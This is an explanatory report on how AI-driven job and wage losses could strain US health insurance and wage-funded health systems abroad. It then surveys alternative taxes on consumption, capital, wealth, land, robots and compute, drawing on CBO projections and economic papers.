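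In November 2026, the federal agency that runs Medicaid let states wait until the end of June 2027 before denying or ending coverage under the Medicaid work requirement (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). By late November, nine states, including California and New York, had said they would use or request this option. They still have to check whether people meet the requirement. Most adults in the expansion group will also have to prove they qualify more often, because they must renew their coverage every six months from January 2027.

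### How many people may become uninsured

About 29.8 million Americans, 8.8% of the population, had no health insurance between February and June 2026, according to *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026). That was 1.8 million more than in 2025, but the increase could be due to chance. Another survey found a clearer rise among adults aged 19 to 64, from 8.9% uninsured in 2024 to 11.2% in 2026, according to *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts* (Steinzor, 2026).

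Kuttner writes that at least five million people lost health insurance in the first half of 2026. The number of uninsured people rose by less than that, which is hard to reconcile with Kuttner's figure unless many of those who lost insurance quickly found other coverage.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, expects the number to keep rising. The table shows its projections from *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance* (CBO, 2026), in millions of people in an average month.

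| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | 26.6 | 30.0 | 34.1 | 35.3 | 37.4 |
| Employer insurance | 165.5 | 166.5 | 167.2 | 168.1 | 170.7 |
| Marketplace plans | 22.4 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| Adults who qualify for Medicaid through the ACA | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 9.4 |

Most of the increase comes from the 2025 law. CBO earlier estimated that the law alone would add 10 million uninsured people by 2034, as summarised in Georgetown CCF's *New CBO Health Coverage Estimates of Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025). CBO released the table's projections in February 2026, before the government let states delay the work requirement, so the rise in 2027 may be somewhat smaller than projected.

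CBO estimates in *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance, 2026 to 2036* that about 60% of uninsured people in 2036 could get subsidised coverage. Some of them may find the plans too expensive even with a subsidy, and others may not know that they qualify.

CBO also expects employer insurance to cover about four million more people in 2036 than in 2026, so its projections do not describe a future in which AI removes a large share of jobs. If that happened, the newly uninsured would be in addition to the 37.4 million.

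### If many employer plans disappeared

Employer plans help keep hospitals in business because they usually pay more than public programmes for the same treatment. Pope cites research which found that marketplace insurers also paid doctors and hospitals substantially less than small employers' plans did in 2021.

Suppose a hospital spends an average of $125 on each of 100 patients. Forty have employer plans that pay $200, and the other 60 have public insurance that pays $90. The hospital has a $900 surplus. If ten of the patients with employer plans move to Marketplace plans that pay $150, the surplus falls to $400. If they move to Medicaid instead, the hospital loses $200. If they become uninsured and cannot pay anything, it loses $1,100.

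A hospital in this position could close unprofitable departments or demand higher prices from the remaining employer plans. Higher prices might lead more small employers to stop offering insurance. Some patients might also stop coming to the hospital. Schaller and Stevens, in *Short-run Effects of Job Loss on Health Conditions*, found that people visited doctors less and used fewer prescription drugs after losing a job that had been their main source of insurance.

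The effect on individual insurance would depend on who bought it. Insurers must generally charge customers of the same age in the same area the same price whether they are healthy or sick, so average medical costs largely determine the premium. Suppose 100 customers cost an average of $5,600 a year, and 50 laid-off workers who cost an average of $5,000 join them. The average falls to $5,400. If only the ten sickest of those workers join, at $15,000 each, the average instead rises to about $6,450. Subsidies can therefore lower premiums by attracting healthier customers. CBO estimated that extending the larger subsidies permanently would have reduced benchmark premiums by an average of 7.6%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Permanent health tax credit extension would insure 3.8 million*.

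The federal government would also pay more for each person who moved to Medicaid. It subsidises employer insurance mainly by not taxing the premiums. CBO's figures for 2026 imply that this costs about $2,900 per person, compared with about $10,000 for each adult who qualifies for Medicaid through the ACA. If five million people moved from employer plans to Medicaid, federal costs would rise by roughly $36 billion a year, not counting any lost taxes on their wages.

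Employer insurance could shrink even if AI did not reduce total employment. Firms with 50 or more full-time workers must offer health insurance or pay a penalty, but smaller firms are exempt. According to Pope, the share of firms with 10 to 49 workers that offer insurance fell from 67% in 2019 to 54% in 2025, while the share among larger firms fell only from 94% to 91%. If AI allowed small companies to replace large ones, more people might work for employers that do not offer a plan.

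### Staying in a job for the insurance

Some people avoid these problems by staying in a job they would rather leave. In a 2025 Gallup survey, almost a quarter of workers who relied on employer insurance said they did this to keep their coverage, according to Axios' *Health insurance traps a quarter of U.S. workers in unwanted jobs*. Gallup estimates the total at 23 million people. The share was 30% among women, 20% among men, and 41% among workers with three or more chronic conditions.

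These are people's own explanations, and many probably have other reasons to stay too. Still, needing insurance could make it harder for workers to adapt to AI. An accountant with diabetes might want to retrain before AI takes over the job, but stay until laid off to keep the health plan. If many older employees stay for their insurance, firms also have fewer openings for young people.

### Employer money for individual plans

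Employers could loosen the link between jobs and insurance by giving workers tax-free money to buy their own plans. A worker who changed jobs could then keep the same insurer and doctors. This approach could also bring more healthy people into the individual market. In *Has the health coverage-employment decoupling moment arrived*, from Becker's, the health insurance executive Sharon Williams argues that a broader group of customers would be more stable than many small ones that people keep entering and leaving.

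This could cost the government little, because employer premiums are already tax-free. 710 KNUS's *Republican health care plan would reduce premiums by 11%, CBO says* describes a House bill that would change the rules for such employer payments. CBO estimated that the bill would reduce the federal deficit by $35.6 billion by 2035, but that figure also includes the effects of the bill's other measures.

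The main weakness is that the employer stops contributing when the job ends. Suppose a plan costs $800 a month and the employer pays $600. After a layoff, the worker can keep the plan but must pay the full $800 unless a subsidy covers part of it. Williams also doubts that the current market works well enough for people to choose and buy their own insurance. If firms with mostly sick employees were the first to send them to the individual market, premiums there would rise.

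### Larger Marketplace subsidies

Bringing back the larger subsidies would do more for people without a job. The single worker whose income was $65,000 in the year of the layoff would get a subsidy again, and people with lower incomes would pay less. But parents in states without Medicaid expansion would still get no subsidy if their income was below the poverty line, unless Congress changed that limit too.

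CBO estimated in 2025 that extending the subsidies permanently would cost $350 billion over ten years and insure 3.6 million more people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Extending Obamacare subsidies means 3.6 million more insured at $350B cost*. That is nearly $10,000 a year for each additional insured person. The cost per person is high partly because much of the money would go to people who would have bought insurance anyway. Republicans such as Representative Jodey Arrington also object that some of it would go to people with high incomes.

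Pope argues that CBO's estimate is far too low because employers would stop offering insurance. Workers normally cannot get a Marketplace subsidy if their employer offers an affordable plan. He calculates that the larger subsidies would be worth 65% more on average than the tax break for employer insurance, so many workers would be better off without an employer plan. If every employer dropped its plan, the government would pay another $250 billion a year.

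That is an upper limit, and employers may be reluctant to take away a benefit that workers value. EBRI notes that people also predicted employer insurance would collapse after the ACA passed, and it has not. Some movement away from employer plans could even help workers who lose their jobs. A worker who already had a subsidised Marketplace plan could keep it after a layoff, and the subsidy would grow as the household's income fell, as long as that income stayed above the poverty line.

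### Universal public insurance

With public insurance for everyone, health coverage would not depend on having a job at all. Under the proposal Edwards supports, the government would automatically enrol all Americans in one public plan, which would replace Medicare and Medicaid. People could buy private insurance for extra benefits, and she cites an estimate by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav that two thirds would want to. The office worker's family would stay insured throughout the year without work and would not have to meet deadlines or estimate their income.

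The federal government already plans to spend $2.4 trillion on health insurance subsidies in 2026, or 7.4% of GDP, according to CBO. Edwards argues that a single plan could use this money better, with less administration and more power to negotiate prices. But the government would also have to replace the premiums that employers and workers now pay. Based on average family and single premiums, coverage costs $7,100 to $9,800 per person, so covering the 166.5 million people with employer insurance would cost about $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year.

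Much of this would replace existing spending. If employers turned the premiums they no longer paid into wages, the government would collect about $470 billion more in tax. It could also save money by paying hospitals less than employer plans do, although hospitals that depend on the higher payments would have to cut their costs. Kuttner, who supports universal Medicare, warns that the government would take on higher costs unless the country changed how it provides care. Williams rejects a single public insurer because she thinks the country lacks the infrastructure for one.

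The change would also require higher taxes, while most of the savings on premiums would initially go to employers. The political scientist Jacob Hacker proposes a more gradual approach called "Medicare Part E", in which employers would have to either provide good insurance or pay for their workers to join Medicare. This could cover everyone without the government having to replace all employer premiums at once.

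Under Hacker's plan, a laid-off worker could move to Medicare without losing coverage. But employers would pay only for their current workers. If a company replaced 900 of its 1,000 workers with AI, its payments would fall by about 90%, and taxpayers would have to pay for the coverage of the former employees who did not find another job.

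## What falling wages would do to publicly funded health care

In most rich countries, people who lose a job keep their health coverage, because either the law covers every resident or the state pays contributions for people without wages. But much of the money for doctors and hospitals comes from taxes and contributions on wages. If AI reduced the share of national income that goes to workers, a country could still promise everyone care but not have enough money to provide it. The size of the shortfall would depend on what the country taxes and whether AI also makes care cheaper.

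### What a contribution on wages raises

Suppose a country charges a health contribution of 15% on all wages, and wages make up 60% of national income. The contribution raises 9% of national income. If wages fall to 30% of national income, the same rate raises only 4.5%. But if national income also doubles, total wages stay the same, and the contribution raises as much money as before.

Whether that sum is enough depends on the cost of care. The table starts from a national income of 100 and health costs of 9, and shows what happens after income doubles and workers' share of it halves.

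| Change in health costs | New cost | Money raised at 15% | Rate needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 9 | 9 | 15% |
| Growth of 50% | 13.5 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Growth in line with national income | 18 | 9 | 30% |

In the last row, the country is twice as rich and spends the same share of its income on health, yet the contribution rate has to double. If workers' share fell further, to 15%, the rate would have to reach 60%. With a workers' share below 9%, even taking all wages would not pay for the care.

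The growth might also come too late or be too small. If workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, national income has to grow by 20% to keep contributions at 9. If it grows by only 10%, they drop to 8.25. Total wages could also shrink while the economy grows, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation. Wages in that model fall by 64%, so a country that had charged 15% of wages would have to charge about 42% to collect the same amount.

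### Germany's public insurers

Germany comes close to this example, because its public health insurers cover most of the population and get most of their money from contributions. IW (2026), a German economic research institute, explains that all members pay a general rate of 14.6% into a central fund, which distributes the money among the insurers according to their members' characteristics and use of care. An insurer that needs more money charges its own members an additional rate. Employers pay half of both rates.

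The additional rate averaged about 1.4% in 2022. The official average for 2026 is 2.9%, which brings the total rate to 17.5%, but insurers charged an average of 3.13% in January, according to DAK-Gesundheit's *Beitragsentwicklung in der Sozialversicherung* (2026).

Contributions made up about 94% of the system's income from January to July 2026, based on the health ministry's *Monatsstatistik über Einnahmen, Ausgaben und Finanzen der GKV* (2026). Some of these contributions come from pensioners, whose payments would not stop if workers lost their jobs. But German state pensions also depend heavily on contributions from wages.

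Germans who lose their jobs stay insured with the same access to care, but health insurers receive less money for them. For a worker who earns €4,000 a month, insurers receive about €700 a month in contributions at the official rate. If the worker loses the job, unemployment insurance pays contributions based on 80% of the former wage, which lowers the amount to €560. If the worker uses up those benefits and moves to basic income support, the amount falls again, because the federal government pays only a flat monthly sum far below €700.

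The insurers have little money to absorb such losses. In the first nine months of 2026, their spending grew 6.9% while contributions grew 4.1%, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *GKV-Finanzen* (2026). They still had a surplus of €3.4 billion because they had raised their rates in January, as APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Kassen mit Überschuss, trotzdem „keine Entwarnung”* reports. The surplus lifted their reserves to €8.3 billion, enough to cover about eight days of spending.

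If contributions fell by 10%, the insurers would therefore soon have to raise the total rate from 17.5% to about 19.4%. That would make people more expensive to employ and give firms another reason to use AI instead.

Germany was heading for a similar rate even without AI. In its bill to stabilise contribution rates, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stabilisierung der Beitragssätze in der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government warned that the total could reach 19.3% by 2030, mainly because of growth in spending. DKI, a hospital research institute, puts more weight on the weak economy. It estimates that insurers would have collected about €42 billion more between 2022 and 2025 if Germany had grown as fast as the EU average. Hospitals have an interest in that explanation, and €42 billion is only about 3% of what the insurers spent in those years. Still,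 the estimate shows that a few years of slow growth can cost a wage-funded system a lot of money.

Parliament has since passed the law, and officials now expect the average additional rate to stay at 2.9% in 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Schätzerkreis rechnet mit stabilem Zusatzbeitragssatz* (2026). The most important measure in the government's draft prevents payments to hospitals, doctors and other providers from growing faster than the average income on which members pay contributions. The government expected this limit to save €4.4 billion in 2027 and almost €19 billion in 2030.

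The limit protects insurers from a fall in wages by shifting the loss to providers. If AI kept average wages flat for five years while a hospital's costs rose by 3% a year, payments that covered all its costs at the start would cover only 86% of them by the end. The hospital would have to become more efficient, cut its staff's pay or treat fewer patients.

The effect on insurers also depends on whose income falls, because Germans pay no health insurance contributions on earnings above a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is €6,000 a month. If AI cuts a manager's salary from €10,000 to €7,000, insurers lose no contributions. If it cuts a clerk's salary from €4,000 to €2,800, they lose 30% of the contributions on that salary.

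### Systems that rely on general taxes

The United Kingdom and Denmark pay for most health care from general taxes, so treatment does not depend on anyone's contributions. Their governments can also use taxes on profits, property and spending, which makes their health systems less vulnerable to falling wages, though far from immune.

Suppose a government taxes wages at 20% and all other income at 10%. When wages are 60 out of a national income of 100, it collects 12 from wages and 4 from other income, or 16 in total. If wages fall to 30 and other income rises to 70, it collects 6 and 7, or 13. Its revenue falls by about 19%, while revenue from a contribution charged only on wages would fall by 50%.

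Governments that fund health care from general taxes still get much of their money from workers. In the UK, income tax and National Insurance, a charge on earnings, bring in more than two fifths of government revenue. In Denmark, personal income tax accounts for about half of tax revenue. Denmark also taxes unemployment benefits, so people who lose their jobs continue to pay, but this tax only recovers part of what the government paid them.

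The United States would be in a worse position, because about three quarters of its federal tax revenue comes from labour and it has no federal value-added tax. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give the labour figure and expect AI to reduce payroll tax revenue as a share of GDP just as more people need government help. Switching American health care to general taxation would therefore remove much less of the risk than it might seem, unless the country also changed what it taxes.

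Health care funded from general taxes also has to compete with other public spending. Germany's health insurance contributions can pay only for health insurance, whereas a British chancellor who has to support millions of unemployed people can hold down the health budget to do it. Patients in a tax-funded system would more likely face longer waiting times and older equipment than a system that runs out of money on a particular date.

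### Medicare's hospital fund

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, uses both methods. A payroll tax pays for most of Part A, which covers hospital stays and some care afterwards. Parts B and D, which cover doctors, outpatient treatment and prescription drugs, get 75% of their income from the federal government and most of the rest from premiums, according to the Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). Each year, the government adjusts premiums and its own payments to match expected costs, so Parts B and D cannot run out of money the way Part A can.

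Employees and employers each pay 1.45% of wages into the hospital fund, with no upper limit on earnings, and high earners pay an extra 0.9%. In 2025, this tax brought in $403.2 billion of the fund's $462.4 billion income, or 87%. The Medicare Trustees (2026) expect the fund to start running deficits in 2027 and to use up its reserves in the second quarter of 2033. Its income would then cover 89% of its costs.

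These projections do not assume that AI takes over most work. The table shows how much earlier the reserves would run out if payroll tax revenue were lower than projected every year from 2027. It uses the trustees' yearly figures, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare* (2026), and leaves out the interest the fund would lose.

| Payroll tax revenue compared with the projection | Year the reserves run out | Share of costs that income would cover that year |
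|---|---|---|
| As projected | 2033 | 89% |
| 10% lower | 2030 | 85% |
| 20% lower | 2029 | 78% |
| 30% lower | 2028 | 72% |

Smaller shocks have moved the date before. In 2009, the trustees brought it forward by two years because the recession had reduced payroll tax revenue. In 2011, they brought it forward by five years, from 2029 to 2024, after unemployment was higher and wage growth slower than expected. Strong employment and wage growth later helped to delay it.

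Nobody knows exactly what would happen if the reserves ran out. By law, the government could not fill the gap with general revenue unless Congress approved it. The agency that runs Medicare might pay hospitals late or pay them less, but the Congressional Research Service notes that both options are legally untested. In 1970 the trustees thought the fund had two years left, and they have continued to predict that it would run out, but Congress has always acted before it did.

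Under the trustees' assumptions, which include continued wage growth, Congress could keep the fund solvent for 75 years with a modest tax increase, by immediately raising the combined rate from 2.90% to 3.46%. The fund's costs in 2026 equal 3.49% of taxable wages. If those wages halved and costs stayed the same, that share would rise to about 7%.

Medicare Parts B and D would still cover their costs, but the government would have to raise the money to fund them. The trustees estimate that the government's payments to Parts B and D took up 17.6% of federal income tax revenue in 2025 and will take up 28.6% in 2040. The share would rise faster if income from work fell and the government did not tax other income more.

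Unlike German or British coverage, Medicare also depends on past employment. Most people get Part A, which covers hospital care, without a premium because they or their spouse paid payroll taxes for at least ten years. That rule protects today's 60-year-old accountant, but a 20-year-old who never finds steady work, and whose spouse doesn't either, could reach 65 without qualifying for premium-free coverage.

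### France's levy on nearly all income

France has already moved much of its health funding away from wages. In 1991, it introduced the *contribution sociale généralisée* (CSG), a levy on wages, pensions, unemployment benefits, rents and investment income. In 1998, the government raised the main rate from 3.4% to 7.5% and cut the employee health contribution from 5.5% of wages to 0.75%. A rise of 4.1 percentage points made up for a cut of 4.75 points because the levy applied to more kinds of income. In 2018, the government raised the rate on wages to 9.2% and abolished the rest of the employee health contribution.

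The advantage of such a levy is that its revenue doesn't depend on the share of income paid as wages. In the earlier example, a 9% levy on all national income raises as much as a 15% contribution from wages when wages are 60% of income. If wages fall to 30%, the levy still raises 9% of national income, and if national income doubles, it raises twice as much money.

The real CSG would not work this well. Employers still pay large health contributions on wages, and most of the levy's revenue comes from earnings because most French people get most of their income from work. If wages fell, investment income would have to replace the lost earnings, and the levy would have to tax it. The CSG taxes individuals, so if an AI company kept its profits, the levy would raise nothing from them until shareholders received them.

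The change also left many pensioners worse off, because they paid the higher levy without the cut in contributions that workers received. After protests in 2018, the government lowered the rate again for pensioners on middle incomes. Germany, by contrast, is reducing its federal grant to the health system from €14.5 billion to €13.15 billion in 2027 to save money elsewhere in the budget, which makes the system slightly more dependent on wages.

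### Whether AI could make care cheaper

Health systems could manage with less money if AI reduced their costs. In *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023), Sahni, Stein and colleagues estimated that wider use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending within five years without making care worse. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the potential savings may now be larger. But hospitals, doctors and insurers might not achieve them.

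If German spending and contributions kept growing at their 2026 rates, a one-time saving of 10% would be gone in about four years. AI would have to slow the growth of costs every year to make a lasting difference.

Health care costs have been hard to control partly because care takes so much human labour. Washing a patient takes a nurse about as long as it did 50 years ago, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour. Hospitals must still raise nurses' pay roughly in line with other wages, or too many nurses would leave. Care therefore becomes more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol. AI could make this worse if it raised productivity and pay in other industries before it could do much of a nurse's work.

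If AI pushed wages down instead, care would become cheaper to provide. Suppose a health system spends 9, including 6 on staff, and is funded entirely by a contribution on wages. If all wages halve, its costs fall to 6 and its revenue falls to 4.5. The shortfall is 1.5, compared with 4.5 if staff pay had not changed. But much of the saving would come from the pay of nurses and carers, and a government might not be able to cut their pay that far.

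US law raises Medicare's payments to hospitals each year by less than the increase in their input prices. The difference equals productivity growth in the wider economy, on the assumption that hospitals can become more efficient as quickly as other businesses. Medicare's trustees expect this growth to be 1% a year in the long run, but say that health providers' productivity has historically grown more slowly. If AI raised productivity growth elsewhere to 3% a year and the deduction rose to match, payments would fall 26% behind hospitals' input prices in ten years, compared with 10% at the expected rate. Medicare would save money, but hospitals that could not use AI to the same extent might treat fewer Medicare patients.

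Making one task cheaper does not necessarily reduce total spending either. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44% and helped doctors find 29% more cancers. If that leads to earlier treatment, it is good for patients and could prevent some expensive care later. But reading scans is a small part of the cost of treating breast cancer, and more diagnoses mean more treatment, at least at first.

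Cheaper tests may also lead doctors to order more of them. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 scans at $200 each, and one in ten leads to treatment that costs $1,000. Total spending is $300,000. If AI cuts the price of a scan to $120 and doctors order twice as many, with the same share leading to treatment, spending rises to $440,000. Some of the extra patients may benefit a lot, but the health system needs more money.

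The Medicare Trustees write that most advances in health technology have so far increased spending, and that nobody knows whether future ones will. AGI could be different because it could do the work of nurses and surgeons in addition to reading scans. If robots were cheap enough, the cost of care might stay the same or fall while national income grew. The 15% contribution in the first row of the table could then be enough even after workers' share of income had halved.

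The order in which AI takes over different kinds of work could therefore matter a great deal. If AI replaces office workers years before robots can care for patients, a health system funded from wages would lose contributions while still paying for nearly as many nurses and carers as before.

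## How governments could raise money when wages shrink

As wages shrink, governments could raise more money by taxing what people buy, the owners of companies and land, or the use of AI. Broad taxes on consumption or capital could replace much more of the lost revenue than a special tax on AI, but a consumption tax also falls on people who have just lost their income. The job losses measured so far are too small for governments to need a replacement for taxes on wages. They would need one if there were mass job loss, and even more so if most paid work ended.

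### How much revenue comes from work

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from income and payroll taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). State and local governments rely more on other taxes. Across all levels of government, individual income taxes raised 39.9% of tax revenue in 2023, social insurance taxes 24%, consumption taxes 16.8%, property taxes 11% and corporate income taxes 8.3%, according to Tax Foundation's *US tax revenue by tax type*.

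In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, personal income taxes made up about 24.5% of tax revenue in 2023, based on the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Social security contributions raise a similar share, so about half of all tax revenue comes from these two sources. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and rents, so the share that comes from labour is a little lower. This dependence has been growing, and social security contributions rose as a share of GDP between 2023 and 2024 in 26 of the 36 countries with data (OECD, 2025).

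ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* argues that a fall in labour's share of income threatens tax revenue less than it seems to. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calculated that the share would have to drop from 57% to 52% within a single year, or to about 21% over a decade, before revenue fell. Economic growth makes up for smaller drops. With the tax rates from the earlier example, 20% on wages and 10% on other income, a drop from 57% to 21% would cut revenue from 15.7% of national income to 12.1%. The economy would have to grow by 30% to keep revenue from falling.

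ITIF considers such a large fall too extreme to plan for. No fall measured so far comes close, but in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, workers' share falls to 18%. Steady revenue might also not be enough if millions more people needed support.

### The most that a tax on wages can raise

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect the problem to develop in two stages. In the first, wages shrink, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments can tax their purchases. In the second, a growing share of output goes to AI systems, for example as chips and power stations to run more AI, so a tax on what people buy misses much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

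They also work out the largest share of national income that a tax on wages can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is labour's share. ε is the percentage by which taxable work falls when a tax cuts take-home pay per hour by 1%.

A higher tax rate takes more of each dollar of wages, but people work less, so there are fewer dollars to tax. Hourly pay rises somewhat as labour becomes scarcer, which partly offsets the loss. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying this rate by labour's share gives the limit. The table shows the results when ε is 1.

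| Capital's share (α) | Labour's share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most the tax can raise, as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 91% | 9.1% |

US governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. If labour's share of GDP fell to a third, they would have to take 75% of all wages to raise that much from workers alone. The result depends less on ε as labour's share falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit in the last row is still only 9.5%.

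These are limits, and no one recommends such high rates. They are also shares of income, so if national income grew tenfold, 9.1% of it would be more than twice as much as 37.5% of today's income.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement for the first stage is a tax on consumption, such as a value-added tax (VAT). It taxes money from any source, including dividends and old savings, when someone spends it. If the rate stays the same over time, it also gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving.

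One estimate is that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace all US taxes, because consumption makes up about two thirds of income. A $100 coat would then cost $137.50. The estimate assumes the tax covers everything people buy and doesn't lead them to spend less. If people saved more, the rate would have to be higher. In Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, households save 56% of output, so a tax on the rest would have to be about 57% to raise the same share of output.

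Everyone who spends money pays this tax, including people who have lost their jobs. A laid-off worker pays little income tax but still has to buy food. If that worker lives on $30,000 a year from savings and benefits, a 37.5% tax means the money buys about $21,800 worth of goods. Retired people would also pay the tax when they spent savings they had already paid income tax on.

Korinek and Lockwood propose returning part of the revenue in equal payments. Suppose one person buys $20,000 of goods a year and another buys $200,000. At a rate of 37.5%, they pay $7,500 and $75,000 in tax. If each then receives $10,000, the first gains $2,500 and the second pays a net $65,000. This protects poorer people only if the government makes the payments. It would also need a higher rate to fund them, because 37.5% only replaces current revenue.

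High consumption taxes encourage people to pay in cash without a receipt or to do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand because a dishwasher has become too expensive. Korinek and Lockwood suggest different rates for different goods to reduce these problems. The economist Matthew Weinzierl doubts that this would be worth the complexity. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), his reply to an earlier draft, he adds that fairly low rates might be enough if AI made countries much richer.

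Some opponents of AI taxes also favour taxing consumption. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu supports a shift toward consumption taxes however capable AI becomes. This would be a bigger change for the United States than for most rich countries, because the United States has no national VAT.

### Final services and inputs to production

A tax on AI can have very different effects depending on who uses the AI. A student who pays for an AI tutor is buying a final service. An insurer that uses the same model to process claims is buying an input, something it needs to produce what it sells. In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the student's purchase but generally not the insurer's.

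Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims for $100 with AI or for $105 with older software. A 10% tax on AI would raise its cost to $110, so the insurer would use the older software. The government would collect nothing, and the work would cost $5 more than it needs to. VAT avoids this problem because businesses can reclaim the tax on their inputs, so only the final customer pays.

The case for exempting businesses is weaker when they would otherwise employ a person. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in the OECD. If AI replaces an employee who costs $105, the government loses about $35 in taxes and may also have to pay unemployment benefits. Bill Gates has called for taxes on robots and AI tokens because he thinks the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov,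 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

Taxing machines that replace workers could also lead companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument, but note that it would lose its force once human labour was worth very little.

Another drawback of exempting businesses is that the student would pay the tax while the insurer would not, even if the insurer had replaced all its claims staff. The government could then tax the insurer's savings only through taxes on its profits or its customers' spending.

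In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize politicians for choosing between taxes before deciding what the tax is for. The two main aims, discouraging automation and raising money, conflict because a tax that deters companies from automating raises little.

### Profits and other income from capital

Most countries already tax profits, dividends, interest and capital gains. Owners of capital pay these taxes at first, but if they respond by investing less, workers and customers may bear part of the cost through lower wages and higher prices.

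How much a tax reduces investment depends on the kind of return it applies to. The normal return is the minimum that persuades someone to invest. Economists use "rent" for any return above that, such as the extra profit of a company with no serious competitors. Suppose investors want at least 5%. If a data centre earns exactly 5%, a 40% tax leaves them with 3%, and nobody builds it. If an AI company earns 30%, a 40% tax on the 25 points above the normal return leaves its investors with 20%, still well above the 5% they want.

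Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour high taxes on rents. They would tax the normal return in the first stage only if the government could not raise enough from consumption. A rent can be hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks. Suppose ten AI start-ups cost $100 million each, nine fail, and the tenth pays back $1.2 billion. Investors have made $200 million overall. A 50% tax on the tenth company's profit of $1.1 billion would take $550 million, leaving them with a loss of $350 million.

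Corporate taxes currently raise little from AI. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali cites effective tax rates of 1.4% to 7.9% for all of these except Nvidia, compared with the standard rate of 21%.

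One of these breaks lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to end it for data centres. Researchers at the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment, would rather treat all industries alike and tax the resulting profits. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy proposes broader changes, including taxing increases in people's wealth as they occur or when the wealth passes to heirs.

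### Wealth

A wealth tax applies every year to what people own. It can raise money from an AI founder whose shares have soared but who sells none of them and takes a small salary. A rate that looks low can still take a large share of what an asset earns. If an asset earns 5% a year, a 2% wealth tax takes 40% of the return. The government also has to estimate what private companies are worth, and owners may have to sell shares to pay the tax.

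In Wossnig's simulation of an automated economy, wealth taxes reduced inequality far more than an income tax that funded a universal payment. Under the wealth taxes, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from 0.63 to about 0.15. The simulation assumes that owners shelter some of their wealth from the tax and gradually move about 2% of households' shareholdings abroad for each percentage point of tax. Wossnig presents the results as comparisons between policies under these assumptions, not as forecasts.

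In theory, a single unexpected tax on existing wealth would do less harm, because owners could not avoid it by investing less. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical. Many people would see it as expropriation, and investors might expect the government to do it again. Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, paid in shares, for example, could raise a great deal but might make people reluctant to invest in the next AI company.

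### Land and other fixed assets

A tax on the value of land, excluding buildings, does not reduce the amount of land. Landlords generally cannot pass the tax on to tenants, because they already charge as much as tenants will pay. Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to radio frequencies, satellite orbits and perhaps datasets that no one can recreate.

A tax on land income would suit an economy like the one in Barnett's model, where wages fall because land stays scarce while AI multiplies the labour supply. In the example based on his formula, land earned 10% of output. Even taxing all of that income would raise less than half of what US governments collect now.

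Assessors would also have to separate the value of a plot from that of the house on it. The supply of some assets only appears to be fixed. Known deposits of rare earths are limited, for example, but companies could find more, and they will look only if they can profit from what they find. A laid-off homeowner may own valuable land but lack the cash to pay tax on it, though the government could let the owner wait to pay until the house is sold.

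### Robots and compute

A robot tax could be an annual charge on each machine. Factory owners would try to pass the charge on to their customers, who might buy imports made by untaxed robots instead. Deciding what to tax is also hard, since a welding arm, a dishwasher and a program that answers emails all do work that people used to do. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" South Korea avoided this question. Its policy, often called the first robot tax, concerned a tax credit for investment in automation (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*).

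Governments could also tax each job that a company automates. In the earlier example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, replacing one worker reduced an industry's sales by $35, but the company responsible lost only $3.50. A tax of $31.50 would make it take the other companies' losses into account. A company that saved $70 would still automate, while one that saved only $20 after installation costs would not.

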